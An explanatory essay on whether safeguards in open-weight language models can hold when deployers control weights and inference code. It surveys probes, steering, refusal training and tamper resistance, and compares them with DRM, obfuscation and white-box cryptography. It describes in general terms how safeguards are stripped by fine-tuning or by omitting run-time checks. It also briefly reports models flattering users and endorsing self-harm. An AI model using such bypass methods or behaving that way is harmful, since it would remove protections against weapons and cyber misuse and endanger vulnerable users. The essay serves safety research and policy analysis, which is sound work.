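# Whether safeguards in open-weight AI models can survive when the deployer controls the weights and the code

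## What the person running a model controls

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a hosted service. Developers of both kinds add safeguards, which are measures meant to keep a model from helping someone do things like build a weapon or break into a computer. The company hosting a closed model continues to operate its safeguards after release. Whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model, called the deployer, is responsible for operating its safeguards and can try to remove any they dislike.

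As open-weight models have improved, it has become more important to know whether any safeguard can hold when the deployer controls the weights and the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 independent experts guided, puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The answer depends largely on where in the system a safeguard sits, and so on which parts the deployer controls.

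### Weights, activations and inference code

A language model uses arithmetic to turn input text into output text. The weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic, and a large model has billions of them. The public radio station WYSU (2026) compared them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same afterwards unless someone trains the model further or edits them directly.

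Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular input, so the same weights produce different activations for different questions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the numbers in the middle, between the words that go in and the words that come out. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and recalculates those lists layer by layer until the last layer produces a prediction of the next token. Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open-weight model, has 80 layers.

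A model's weights are a large file that does nothing on its own. The inference code is the program that loads the file, then runs the layers in order and picks a token, repeating those last two steps for each new token. It is ordinary software, so a deployer can use the developer's version, use somebody else's, or write a new one.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, which changes the model's weights. Deployers use it to adapt a model to legal drafting or to a minority language. Developers use much the same process to train a model to decline harmful requests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes this refusal training as the industry's predominant protection. A model's refusals therefore depend on weights that every deployer can change. Deployers can fine-tune a model without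 its original training data or training code, and most developers of open-weight models publish neither.

### One request, two routes

When someone types a question about a toxic chemical into a hosted chatbot, the text goes to the provider's computers. The provider can see which account sent it and can close that account. The provider's inference code then runs the model, with other checks around it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built for this stage. A small classifier scores every exchange using the model's activations, and most exchanges pass. Suspicious ones go to a second stage, which takes more compute and combines the small classifier with a separate language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges. Scoring continues while the model generates its answer.

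On real traffic this system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found one prompting trick that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Other providers use similar safeguards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put activation readers into the public versions of Gemini, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) lists moderation models, safety classifiers and monitors of the model's written reasoning at OpenAI.

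The provider can also reverse an update. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses the episode to show that a closed developer can roll back a model and an open one can't. Someone who uses a model through a provider controls only what they type, because the provider decides what runs.

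Now the same question goes to a downloaded copy. The deployer has downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and chosen the inference code. There is no account, and the text can stay on the deployer's machine. The layers compute the activations as they would in a data centre, but no classifier checks them and no filter screens the answer unless the deployer adds these checks. If the model refuses to answer, the refusal comes from the weights, which the deployer can edit.

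The developer also cannot recall the model. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote, and the company could not recall it as it had GPT-4o. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but removal does not affect the copies people already have.

### Where a safeguard can sit

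The two routes suggest a way of sorting safeguards, by what becomes of them once the weights are public.

| Where the safeguard sits | Example | What the deployer of a downloaded copy can do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's service | Account checks, filters, monitors | Nothing is needed: the safeguard stayed with the provider |
| Code shipped with the model | An output filter in the inference code | Leave it out |
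| The weights | Refusal training; unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge | Change the weights, at a cost that varies widely |
| What the model never learned | Keeping dangerous material out of the training data | Teach the model the missing material |
| The hardware | A chip that protects code and data from its owner | Attack the chip, or use another one if the weights are readable there |

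Most of what protects a hosted model is in the service and the shipped code, and a determined deployer can remove either almost immediately. Qi and colleagues conclude that safeguards tied to the weights are one of only a few options left. Casper and colleagues see value in developers releasing filters alongside a model, but they leave filters out of their survey of technical problems particular to open models because anyone with the model can easily disable them. They put training data first because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

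Bengio and colleagues list hardware among the points where deployers can monitor how people use their systems, which works only if the deployer wants to. Trusted hardware is more ambitious because it is meant to constrain the machine's owner.

### Probes and steering

Safeguards that work on activations fall into two rows of this table. Some are trained into the model. RepNoise and TAR, for instance, alter the weights so that harmful material produces activations closer to noise, and the change is stored in the weights file. Others are extra code that reads or changes the activations while the model is running.

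The reading kind is a probe. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues consider, the code takes the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a prompt's $n$ tokens at one layer near the middle of the model and computes

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b.$$

The list of numbers $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. If $s$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the system does something other than simply answer. This check adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The best probes in the study, which were more elaborate than this one, detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as full Gemini models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, the new designs did not significantly lower the success rate of attackers who adjusted their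 prompts to the defence, even though those attackers could only write prompts and couldn't change the code.

Steering is the kind that alters activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction $v$ in the activations that tracks how far a model is behaving as the helpful assistant its developers trained, as opposed to some other character. They then set a floor $c$ along that direction. At certain layers the code measures how far the current activation $h$ lies along $v$, and tops it up if it falls short:

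$$h \leftarrow h + \max(c - h \cdot v,\ 0)\, v.$$

Suppose $v$ has length one and the floor is 5. When the reading is 2, the code adds $3v$ to raise it to 5, and when the reading is 6, it adds nothing. On two open-weight models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this method cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on a set of 1,100 prompts that pushed the model into a bad character and then made a harmful request. Scores on four tests of general ability did not fall. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, the unsteered Llama eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, while the steered one identified the situation as an emergency.

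These are good results, but they don't constrain a deployer who doesn't want the safeguards. Probes and steering are both added to a model that already works without them. The inference code uses the probe's score to make a decision, but no later layer of the model depends on that score. Steering Llama doesn't change its weights file. An unwilling deployer can therefore load the weights into a program that leaves out the extra code. To bind such a person with a run-time safeguard, the developer would have to make the model give useful output only when the check has run, and ordinary probes and steering vectors don't do that. Access to activations can also be used to work against a safeguard. Lu and colleagues found that steering models away from the assistant direction made them more likely to take on other characters.

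Most deployers, though, are not adversaries. A school or small company that builds a chatbot on Llama has its own reasons to want the chatbot to behave well, which makes run-time safeguards attractive. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) attached probes to an unmodified Llama-3.2-3B and tested them on toxic messages to chatbots. The best probe scored 84.5 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of toxic messages caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A separate classifier, which needs its own model call, scored 82.2.

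Steering may even withstand fine-tuning better than safety training does. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that an honesty direction taken from a trusted version of a model still worked on later, fine-tuned versions, though this evidence is for honesty, not refusals. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so a deployer who wants this protection can add it to an open-weight model but not to a closed model reached through its provider's interface.

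### Tamper resistance and the rated safe

Removing a safeguard that is built into the weights takes some work. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort a safeguard withstands from someone who can change the weights. Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changing the weights can't remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder than usual. They compare claims of durability with the ratings of household safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert attacker with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools, but it is still useful because buyers know what was promised.

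A comparable rating for a model would specify the kinds of modification the testers tried, the data they used and how much training they did before they stopped. Besides fine-tuning a model, an attacker can delete parts of the network or edit it in other ways. Qi and colleagues argue that developers who claim general durability must test against that whole range, or else state the narrower claim they have tested. An unlimited rating is unrealistic because, in the view of Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and a practical defence can at best make doing so sufficiently onerous.

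### Accidents and adversaries

A safeguard can also disappear without anyone attacking it. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records may find that the model refuses less than it did before, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which harmless fine-tuning had this effect. Qi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from deliberate removal. They use "average-case safety" for whether an average user will strip out a safeguard by accident, and "worst-case security" for whether any adversary can strip it out.

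A steering vector that still works after fine-tuning protects well against accidents but not at all against an adversary. Qi and colleagues focus on the adversary because, for the gravest harms, a single successful misuse is the failure the safeguard was meant to prevent.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues similarly judge that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, that the use of open-weight models is harder to monitor, and that their release is irreversible. They add that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. They also list the real-world performance of tamper-resistant methods as a gap in the evidence.

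The skill needed to remove safeguards is less of a barrier than it sounds, because someone who strips them from a model can upload the result for others to use without that skill. The comparison with safes therefore overstates how secure models are, since a burglar who opens one safe doesn't open any others for the next burglar. Many people have uploaded such models. In his November 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers openly advertise as lacking safeguards. In May 2026, WYSU reported more than 6,000 made by one recent method alone, compared with about 600 in 2024.

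10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted originals and copies separately, which a search of Hugging Face does not. Between January 2024 and March 2026, it found 3,471 original models with their safeguards deliberately removed and 8,164 compressed copies that other people had repackaged to run on ordinary computers. These figures count uploads, which an AI classifier sorted, and don't measure how much harm anyone did with the models. Taking down one original achieves little because the average original has 2.4 repackaged copies under different accounts, partly on registries other than Hugging Face. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so removing accounts might seem more effective. One of the three, which made 936 of the copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models.

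## Copy protection on discs and games

Film studios and game publishers worked on a version of this problem long before anyone released a language model. Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits what customers can do with a film, song or program they have bought, especially whether they can copy it. The seller typically encrypts the work, scrambling it so that only a device with the right key, a secret number, can restore it. But customers pay to watch the film, so their player has to contain a key and produce the unscrambled picture in their home, where they can examine the player.

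The deployer of an open-weight model has both the weights and the program that runs them, and so is in much the same position as the owner of a copy-protected disc or game. People have been breaking, repairing and suing over DRM for 30 years, and there is some evidence on whether a protection that eventually fails was worth having.

### From DVDs to Blu-ray

The film industry introduced the Content Scramble System (CSS), the encryption on DVDs, around 1996. It used short, 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In October 1999 three programmers released DeCSS, a small program that could decrypt commercial DVDs. Two of them remain anonymous, and the third was a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen. The studios couldn't repair CSS because they couldn't change the discs they had already sold, new discs had to work in the players people already owned, and CSS had no way to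 block a compromised key.

Its successor, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), reached shops on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs in 2006. *Next-Gen DVD Encryption*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, judged AACS very competently designed. AACS keys were much longer, but the bigger change was renewability, the ability to repair or replace a protection after someone has broken it. Each player has an identity number, which it may share with others, and a matching set of keys. The maker of a disc scrambles the film with a random disc key, then stores that key on the disc in several encrypted forms so that every approved player can recover it. If a player's keys leak, makers of later discs leave out the forms those keys could open.

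Attackers tested this within a year. By early 2007 they had extracted keys from software players, the programs that play discs on a PC, and could decrypt any disc sold up to then. The licensing authority, AACS LA, could have blacklisted those programs immediately, but Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) notes that law-abiding customers would then have been unable to play their discs. In April AACS LA announced that it was expiring the old keys and that customers could get new ones through an online update before the new discs arrived. The journalist Jon Healey, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, still called the process "a blunt instrument" because it affected everyone who used the two programs, whatever they had done with them.

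The first discs to reject the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007. People who bought them a few days early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. SlySoft, an Antigua company that sold copying software, then updated its product before the official release so that it could copy the new discs. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted all the others. The authority could blacklist that key too, but its contracts gave manufacturers 90 days' notice. Even without the notice, pressing and shipping new discs would take several weeks.

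Later rounds varied a great deal, as the dates for some versions of the key data on discs show.

| Version | First discs | First public break | Time it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 10 months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | None |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | None |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | 6 months |
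| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 6 months |

These figures probably overstate how well the protection worked, since an attacker can have a working method for months before anyone else learns of it, as SlySoft did. Cracks for individual version 1 discs had also appeared about two months before the general break. Still, revocation made attackers start again and protected some new releases for months. The authority was still issuing new versions in 2022.

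Blacklisting a player's keys couldn't protect discs that people already owned. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), a post on the game theory of blacklisting, adds that the authority must first find out which keys have leaked, and that it may sometimes do better not to blacklist them. Suppose an attacker has one player's keys and uses them privately, releasing the means to decrypt a few films each week. If the authority blacklists the keys, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep them secret and can publish them, which lets others decrypt every older disc. If it does nothing, the weekly releases continue. A clever attacker will release films just slowly enough that the authority prefers not to blacklist the keys.

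Six days later, Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), a post on the same blog, modelled the contest between studios and attackers. In its model, the extra revenue that protection earns from a disc is highest at release and then decays exponentially, with a time constant $L$ that represents the disc's commercial lifetime. Attackers need an average of $C$ days to compromise a new player, and their chance of success is the same every day. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep a share of roughly $C/(C+L)$.

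The simplest case gives the same result. If a break comes $t$ days after release, the studio has already collected a share $1 - e^{-t/L}$ of the extra revenue. Averaging over all the times at which the break might come gives

$$\int_0^\infty \left(1 - e^{-t/L}\right)\frac{1}{C}\,e^{-t/C}\,dt = \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If a break takes three weeks on average ($C$) and the lifetime ($L$) is twelve weeks, the studio keeps a fifth, and if those numbers are swapped, it keeps four fifths. The post's guess was that $C$ would be weeks and $L$ months, which would be bad for AACS, but there was no good data for either number.

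### One copier supplies everyone else

Four Microsoft engineers, including Biddle and England, had already argued in a 2002 workshop paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, that no protection of this kind could keep popular works off file-sharing networks. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share digital works, from swapping discs with friends to file-sharing programs. (The word has since come to mean hidden websites.) They assumed that some users will always get hold of a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy works that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link those people to each other.

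DRM can therefore stop almost every customer from copying a film and still fail, because one expert can defeat it and share an unprotected copy for anyone to download. Biddle and colleagues also distinguished systems by whether breaking one player helps people break others. In a "break once, break everywhere" system, what an attacker learns from one player lets everyone else break theirs. CSS was their prime example. In a stronger system, that knowledge doesn't transfer, which limits the damage, but the attacker can still share the films that the broken player has unlocked.

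The argument depends more on how easily copies spread than its reputation suggests. Biddle and colleagues wrote that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies could reach everyone instantly, but that even weak DRM would be highly effective if people could copy only within isolated groups of friends. Real networks fell in between. In 2002 songs were easy to share, while films were so large that most people would rather pay a few dollars to rent one. Biddle and colleagues also expected companies to stay mostly within the law, and warned sellers that strong protection could backfire by making the paid copy less useful than the free one.

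AI models stripped of their safeguards are easier to distribute than films were in 2002, and they don't need a darknet, because the thousands of uploads that 10a Labs counted are on public sites. Some in the entertainment industry wanted a protection similar to a run-time safeguard, in which devices would look for hidden marks in films and refuse to play unlicensed ones. Biddle and colleagues thought such a detector would be largely meaningless as software on an open computer, because the owner could replace it with a different program. A probe in a downloaded model's inference code has the same weakness.

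### What a few weeks are worth

A publisher may be satisfied with a protection it expects to fail. Denuvo, which publishers have used on PC games since 2014, ties each copy to the buyer's hardware and mixes its checks into the game's own code. In a law journal article, Kaczmarek (2019) reported that Denuvo's sales director, Elmar Fischer, saw initial sales as the focal point. On that view, the protection has to work for only a few weeks.

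William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, measured what those weeks are worth. The German technology site heise reports in *Games* that he studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Attackers cracked some early, some late and some not at all. Volckmann could attribute differences in revenue to the cracks only if their timing was close to random, so he looked for traits that predicted it. He found none, and attackers cracked expensive or well-reviewed games no sooner than others.

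A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its total revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. When the crack came after twelve weeks, the average loss was close to zero. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes Volckmann's conclusion that "there is little justification to employ Denuvo long-term". He added that Denuvo can cause technical problems and that players dislike it.

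The published averages allow a rough estimate of $L$, which the Princeton post lacked. If the loss falls from 20% to 5% in six weeks, $L$ is a little over four weeks. The same curve gives a loss of about 1% at twelve weeks, which fits the rest of the result. Volckmann's study is limited by its use of Steam reviews and player counts in place of sales figures, which publishers rarely disclose. Since every game in the sample had Denuvo, the comparison also leaves out customers who didn't buy because of it.

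The 20% figure also counts against the strongest reading of the darknet argument. Even when a free copy was available almost from the start, these games earned about 80% of what they would otherwise have made. Most people who would have bought them still did, whether out of convenience, honesty or fear of viruses.

In 2026 a hacker known as voices38 cracked the Denuvo copy protection on *DOOM: The Dark Ages*, *Resident Evil Requiem*, *Black Myth: Wukong* and the new *Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced*, according to PCGURU's *A Denuvo beperelte korunk kalózkirályát, de az ugyanúgy folytatja a játékok feltörését* (2026). The magazine also describes an earlier bypass that worked only if players switched off some of Windows's security, which not everyone dared to do. The protection on *Black Myth: Wukong* had held for about a year and a half. On Volckmann's estimates, the game's publisher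 had by then made nearly all the sales that piracy could have displaced, so the crack that players celebrated as a defeat for Denuvo probably cost it very little. A crack in the game's first weeks could have cost the publisher more.

### What the law deterred

Copy protection has also had legal backing. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and making or distributing tools for doing so. The film industry used the law against DeCSS, and in 2000 a federal court in New York barred a hacker magazine from posting the program. Copies still spread on websites, newsgroups and, as Biddle and colleagues noted, T-shirts. One programmer rewrote the program as a 465-stanza poem to argue that code is speech. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen. When AACS LA sent takedown notices over a leaked key in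 2007, the websites Digg and Wikipedia at first tried to remove the key, then gave up. A free DVD-decryption library used by the popular VLC player had a new release in July 2026.

The law worked better on businesses. A company that wants to sell Blu-ray players in ordinary shops needs a licence and has to follow its rules. Princeton CITP predicted early on that AACS would probably limit who could make players but wouldn't stop people sharing films. Courts also closed Napster, the first big music-sharing service, though under ordinary copyright law. Napster depended on a central index, which gave the music companies a single target.

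Lawsuits against people who crack games are rare (Wilson, 2026, *Denuvo is suing someone for cracking their DRM*). In September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 over cracks for 26 games (VGC, 2026, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*), but PCGURU found that the hacker carried on. Later that month the cracking group DenuvOwO shut down. Tagliaferri (2026), in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, describes this as a possible win for the legal campaign by Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, but notes that cracks kept coming. Legal pressure may reduce the number of skilled crackers, which matters when a few people do most of the cracking, but it doesn't affect copies they have already released.

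Section 1201 would probably be little help to the developer of an open-weight model. It protects measures that control access to a work, and a deployer who trains away a model's refusals already has access to the weights, usually under a licence that allows changes. A government that wanted to ban removing safeguards would most likely need a new law, and the history of DeCSS suggests that such a law would be hard to enforce against individuals abroad.

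### How far the comparison holds

The darknet argument applies to open models almost unchanged, but renewability mostly doesn't carry over. AACS LA could make people who wanted to watch new films update their players, because a player with expired keys couldn't show them. A downloaded model needs nothing further from its developer, so its deployer can ignore every update. The developer can put a better safeguard in the next model, much as the studios could protect the next disc, but anyone content with the old model's abilities can keep using it.

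Temporary protection is also less useful for models than for games. Denuvo can succeed by holding for a few weeks, because a game earns most of its money in that time, but instructions for making a weapon may be as dangerous in ten years as they are today. In the Princeton formula, a safeguard that holds for six months against a danger that lasts ten years preserves less than 5% of what a perfect one would.

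That calculation may be too pessimistic, because a safeguard can stop being useful before the danger ends. Once somebody releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, protecting the first one achieves little. That might happen quickly, since open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Defenders can also use a delay to fix vulnerable software or prepare treatments, so even a few months could help a lot. How much a delay helps depends largely on the kind of harm, since software companies can patch a known flaw within days but a new vaccine takes far longer.

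The Denuvo figures also do not transfer directly to AI models, because a game publisher judges protection by sales. The protection succeeds if most people find piracy too much trouble. A safeguard against casual misuse of a model may succeed by a similar standard. For the gravest harms, however, Qi and colleagues count a single successful attack as failure, and a fall of 20% or 5% in average revenue does not measure how likely one determined person is to bypass a safeguard.

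DRM also has an easier task in one respect, because an encrypted film is useless until an attacker finds the key. An open-weight model works without one. Its safeguard has to let the deployer ask about pesticides but refuse questions about nerve agents, even though the same weights produce both answers. A developer could try to make the model require a key, either by hiding the key inside the program or by controlling the hardware, as game console makers do.

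Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent, out of a model, because very few people who download the model need it. Film studios don't have this option, because people who buy a film want all of it.

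## Hiding a secret inside a program

The Blu-ray keys that leaked in early 2007 came from software players, which had to use those keys on computers the attackers owned. Streaming services and payment apps have the same problem, since they keep secret keys on their customers' phones. Most cryptography assumes that an attacker sees only what goes into a program and what comes out. On a customer's phone, an attacker can also stop the program at any step, read its memory and change its instructions. Cryptographers call this the white-box setting, and the deployer of a downloaded AI model has the same access.

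### Scrambled code and self-checking programs

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is hard to understand. A programmer might give every variable a meaningless name, add instructions that do nothing and rearrange the rest. According to *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014), most practical obfuscation works by slowing people down until they give up.

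Self-checking software detects changes to its code by computing a checksum as it runs, a short number that depends on every byte of the code. The program stops if the result differs from the one its maker recorded. An attacker can delete the check, so makers scatter many checks through the code and have them verify one another. Removing them all is laborious, but the checks run on the attacker's machine, and someone who controls the operating system can make them read a clean copy of the code while the processor runs an altered one.

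AI models are harder to protect this way than games. Denuvo puts its checks in code that a player needs to run the game, but if a developer's inference code blocked fine-tuned weights, the deployer could run them with another program.

### The 2001 theorem

A perfect obfuscator would hide everything about a program except what it does. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) proves that no tool can do this for every program.

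Their definition compares two people. One has the obfuscated code. The other can only send inputs to the original program and read its outputs, as if it were in a sealed box. The obfuscator succeeds if the first person can't efficiently work out anything that the second couldn't. Write $C$ for the program and $O(C)$ for its obfuscated version, which must compute the same function and be at most polynomially larger. For every efficient attacker $A$ there must be an efficient simulator $S$ such that, for every program $C$,

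$$\left|\Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|}) = 1]\right| \le \alpha(|C|).$$

Here $S^C$ means that the simulator can query $C$ but not read it, and $1^{|C|}$ gives it only the length of $C$. The error $\alpha$ must shrink faster than the inverse of any polynomial as programs get longer. Because the attacker outputs a single bit, the definition covers only yes-or-no questions about the program. Barak and colleagues deliberately chose this weak requirement because proving it impossible also rules out the stronger versions.

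The theorem is that no efficient obfuscator meets this definition for all programs. Most cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, there are families of programs that even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time can't protect. An attacker given any program that computes the same function as one of these programs can quickly reconstruct the original source code, while someone limited to queries can't tell even one chosen bit of it from a coin flip.

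The proof starts with two programs and two random secret strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each, say, 128 bits long. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the error term above.)

1. Program $C$ outputs $\beta$ if its input is $\alpha$, and zeros otherwise.
2. Program $D$ takes another program as its input. It runs that program on $\alpha$, then outputs 1 if the answer is $\beta$ and 0 if it isn't.
3. Someone who has the obfuscated code of both can feed $C$ to $D$ and get 1, without understanding either of them.
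4. Someone limited to queries would have to guess $\alpha$, or write a program that behaves like $C$ without knowing the secrets. A billion guesses a second for a century would have about one chance in $10^{20}$ of finding $\alpha$.
5. Now replace $C$ with a program that always outputs zeros. The person with the code sees the answer change from 1 to 0, but the person with queries almost certainly notices nothing. The code has therefore given away a fact that queries do not.

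Barak and colleagues join $C$ and $D$ into a single program with a switch that selects between them. Circuits accept only inputs of a fixed size, so the obfuscated $C$ may be too big to feed to $D$. The researchers solve this with a more elaborate $D$, which lets the attacker test a large program piece by piece without revealing the secrets to anyone who can only send queries.

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out hiding some particular useful program or meeting a weaker definition of obfuscation. But letting the obfuscated program make occasional mistakes doesn't get around the theorem. Restricting the tool to simple programs doesn't either, because if factoring large numbers is as hard as most cryptographers believe, even some constant-depth threshold circuits can't be obfuscated. These circuits are a simple kind of neural network,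 made of a few layers of units that each switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Under that assumption, no general method can hide every neural network, although someone might still hide a particular one.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker goals, and one of them, indistinguishability obfuscation, has proved possible. It requires that when one of two programs of the same size that compute the same function is obfuscated, nobody can efficiently tell which one it was. This guarantee is less intuitive because it doesn't promise to hide any particular secret. If every program that computes a given function reveals the secret, the obfuscated program will too.

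In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) from well-studied assumptions. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called the advance an amazing theoretical result but warned that simple calculations would take days. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, still described the technique as "far from practical". *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, which covers work by an Ethereum Foundation research team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a short table could list everything it does, whereas Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights.

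Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in June 2026 that with cautious settings, the expected running times of obfuscated programs exceed the lifetime of the universe. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography* reports that he nevertheless expects progress. He compared the field to zk-SNARKs, a kind of compact cryptographic proof, around 2010, and suggested that researchers and AI tools could now reduce the computation required by orders of magnitude. Making obfuscation practical for a language model would require a reduction of a great many orders of magnitude.

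### The WhibOx contests

White-box cryptography has the narrower aim of hiding one key inside one encryption program. The first designs, from the early 2000s, split the cipher into small steps and replaced each step with a lookup table. The designers scrambled each table's inputs and outputs so that the scrambling cancelled out from one table to the next. The program could then encrypt a message without the key appearing in memory. Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020), in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks*, reported that attackers had broken every published design and that nobody had a provably secure one. Companies still wanted the technology for copy protection and mobile payments, so they built their own designs and kept them secret.

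Barak, in an essay on what the theorem means, calls this kind of protection "fuzzy security". An inventor makes vague claims for a scheme, an industry adopts it, an attacker breaks it and the inventor adjusts it. Nobody defines what the scheme is supposed to guarantee. Barak argues that testing can't replace that definition. If a slightly unreliable adding function passes many hours of tests, it will probably work for ordinary users, but an attacker looks for the odd inputs that the testers didn't try.

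In the WhibOx contests, designers submitted source code with a key hidden in it, and anyone could download the code and try to extract the key. Contestants on both sides could stay anonymous and didn't have to reveal their methods, according to WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017).

| Contest | What the programs did | Entries | Unbroken at the close | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
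| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 0 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 3 | Outlasted the contest |
| 2021 | ECDSA digital signatures | 97 | 0 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA digital signatures | 47 | 0 | Almost 5 days |

Most designs did much worse than the best one. In 2017, 86% of the entries lasted less than a day. Three entries were unbroken when the 2019 contest closed, according to WhibOx (2019), but Goubin and colleagues later broke all three. In 2024, a team largely from Germany's federal information security office broke 46 of the 47 entries, according to the WhibOx (2024) scoreboard.

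The attackers often didn't need to understand the programs. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022), some of whom were on the team that broke the most entries in 2021, describe the team's approach in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*. Taking apart each program by hand would have taken too long, so the team wrote automated attacks and ran them against all the programs. With few exceptions, these attacks recovered the key.

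The contests may make the technology look weaker than it is in practice. They limited the size and running time of the programs. Also, a bank can change the key in its payment app with each update, so a design that lasts four weeks might be good enough. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on updates this way.

### What carries over to neural networks

A model's weights resemble the output of an obfuscator. They compute something useful, but nobody can read billions of numbers and see why the model answers one question and refuses another.

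The 2001 theorem concerns what people can learn from code, whereas someone removing a safeguard wants to change what the model does, so it doesn't prove that safeguards in those weights must fail. A perfect obfuscator would have solved the developer's problem, because having the weights would then give a deployer no more than a chatbot's users already have. The theorem rules out a general tool of that kind, but not a method that works for one model, or one that only makes removal harder, which is all that tamper resistance requires. Researchers have used a separate argument to prove a limit on slowing down fine-tuning.

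Weights are hard to read, but that doesn't protect a safeguard either. Someone who fine-tunes a model supplies examples of the answers they want, and the training algorithm calculates which weights to adjust. They don't need to know where the refusals are stored, much as the WhibOx attackers could extract keys from programs they hadn't deciphered. Changing a few instructions in an ordinary program may crash it, but a small change to a model's weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly, so training can move the model gradually towards the behaviour someone wants.

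### OML, a model that needs permission

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) sets out what it would take to distribute a model that people run on their own machines but can use properly only with its owner's permission. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. For each input $x$, the user sends the owner $h(x)$, a value tied to that input. If the owner approves, they use a secret key to compute a permission token $p_x$ and send it back. The user then runs the model on $x$ and $p_x$. The answer should be close to the original model's with a valid token and much worse without one.

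The simplest version checks the token and then runs the model. Cheng and colleagues reject it because anyone with the code can find and remove the check, just as they could a probe. They want the check so entangled with the model's computation that removing it would destroy what the model has learned. They define success through two games, in which the attacker has the complete protected model and can get $N$ authorised answers.

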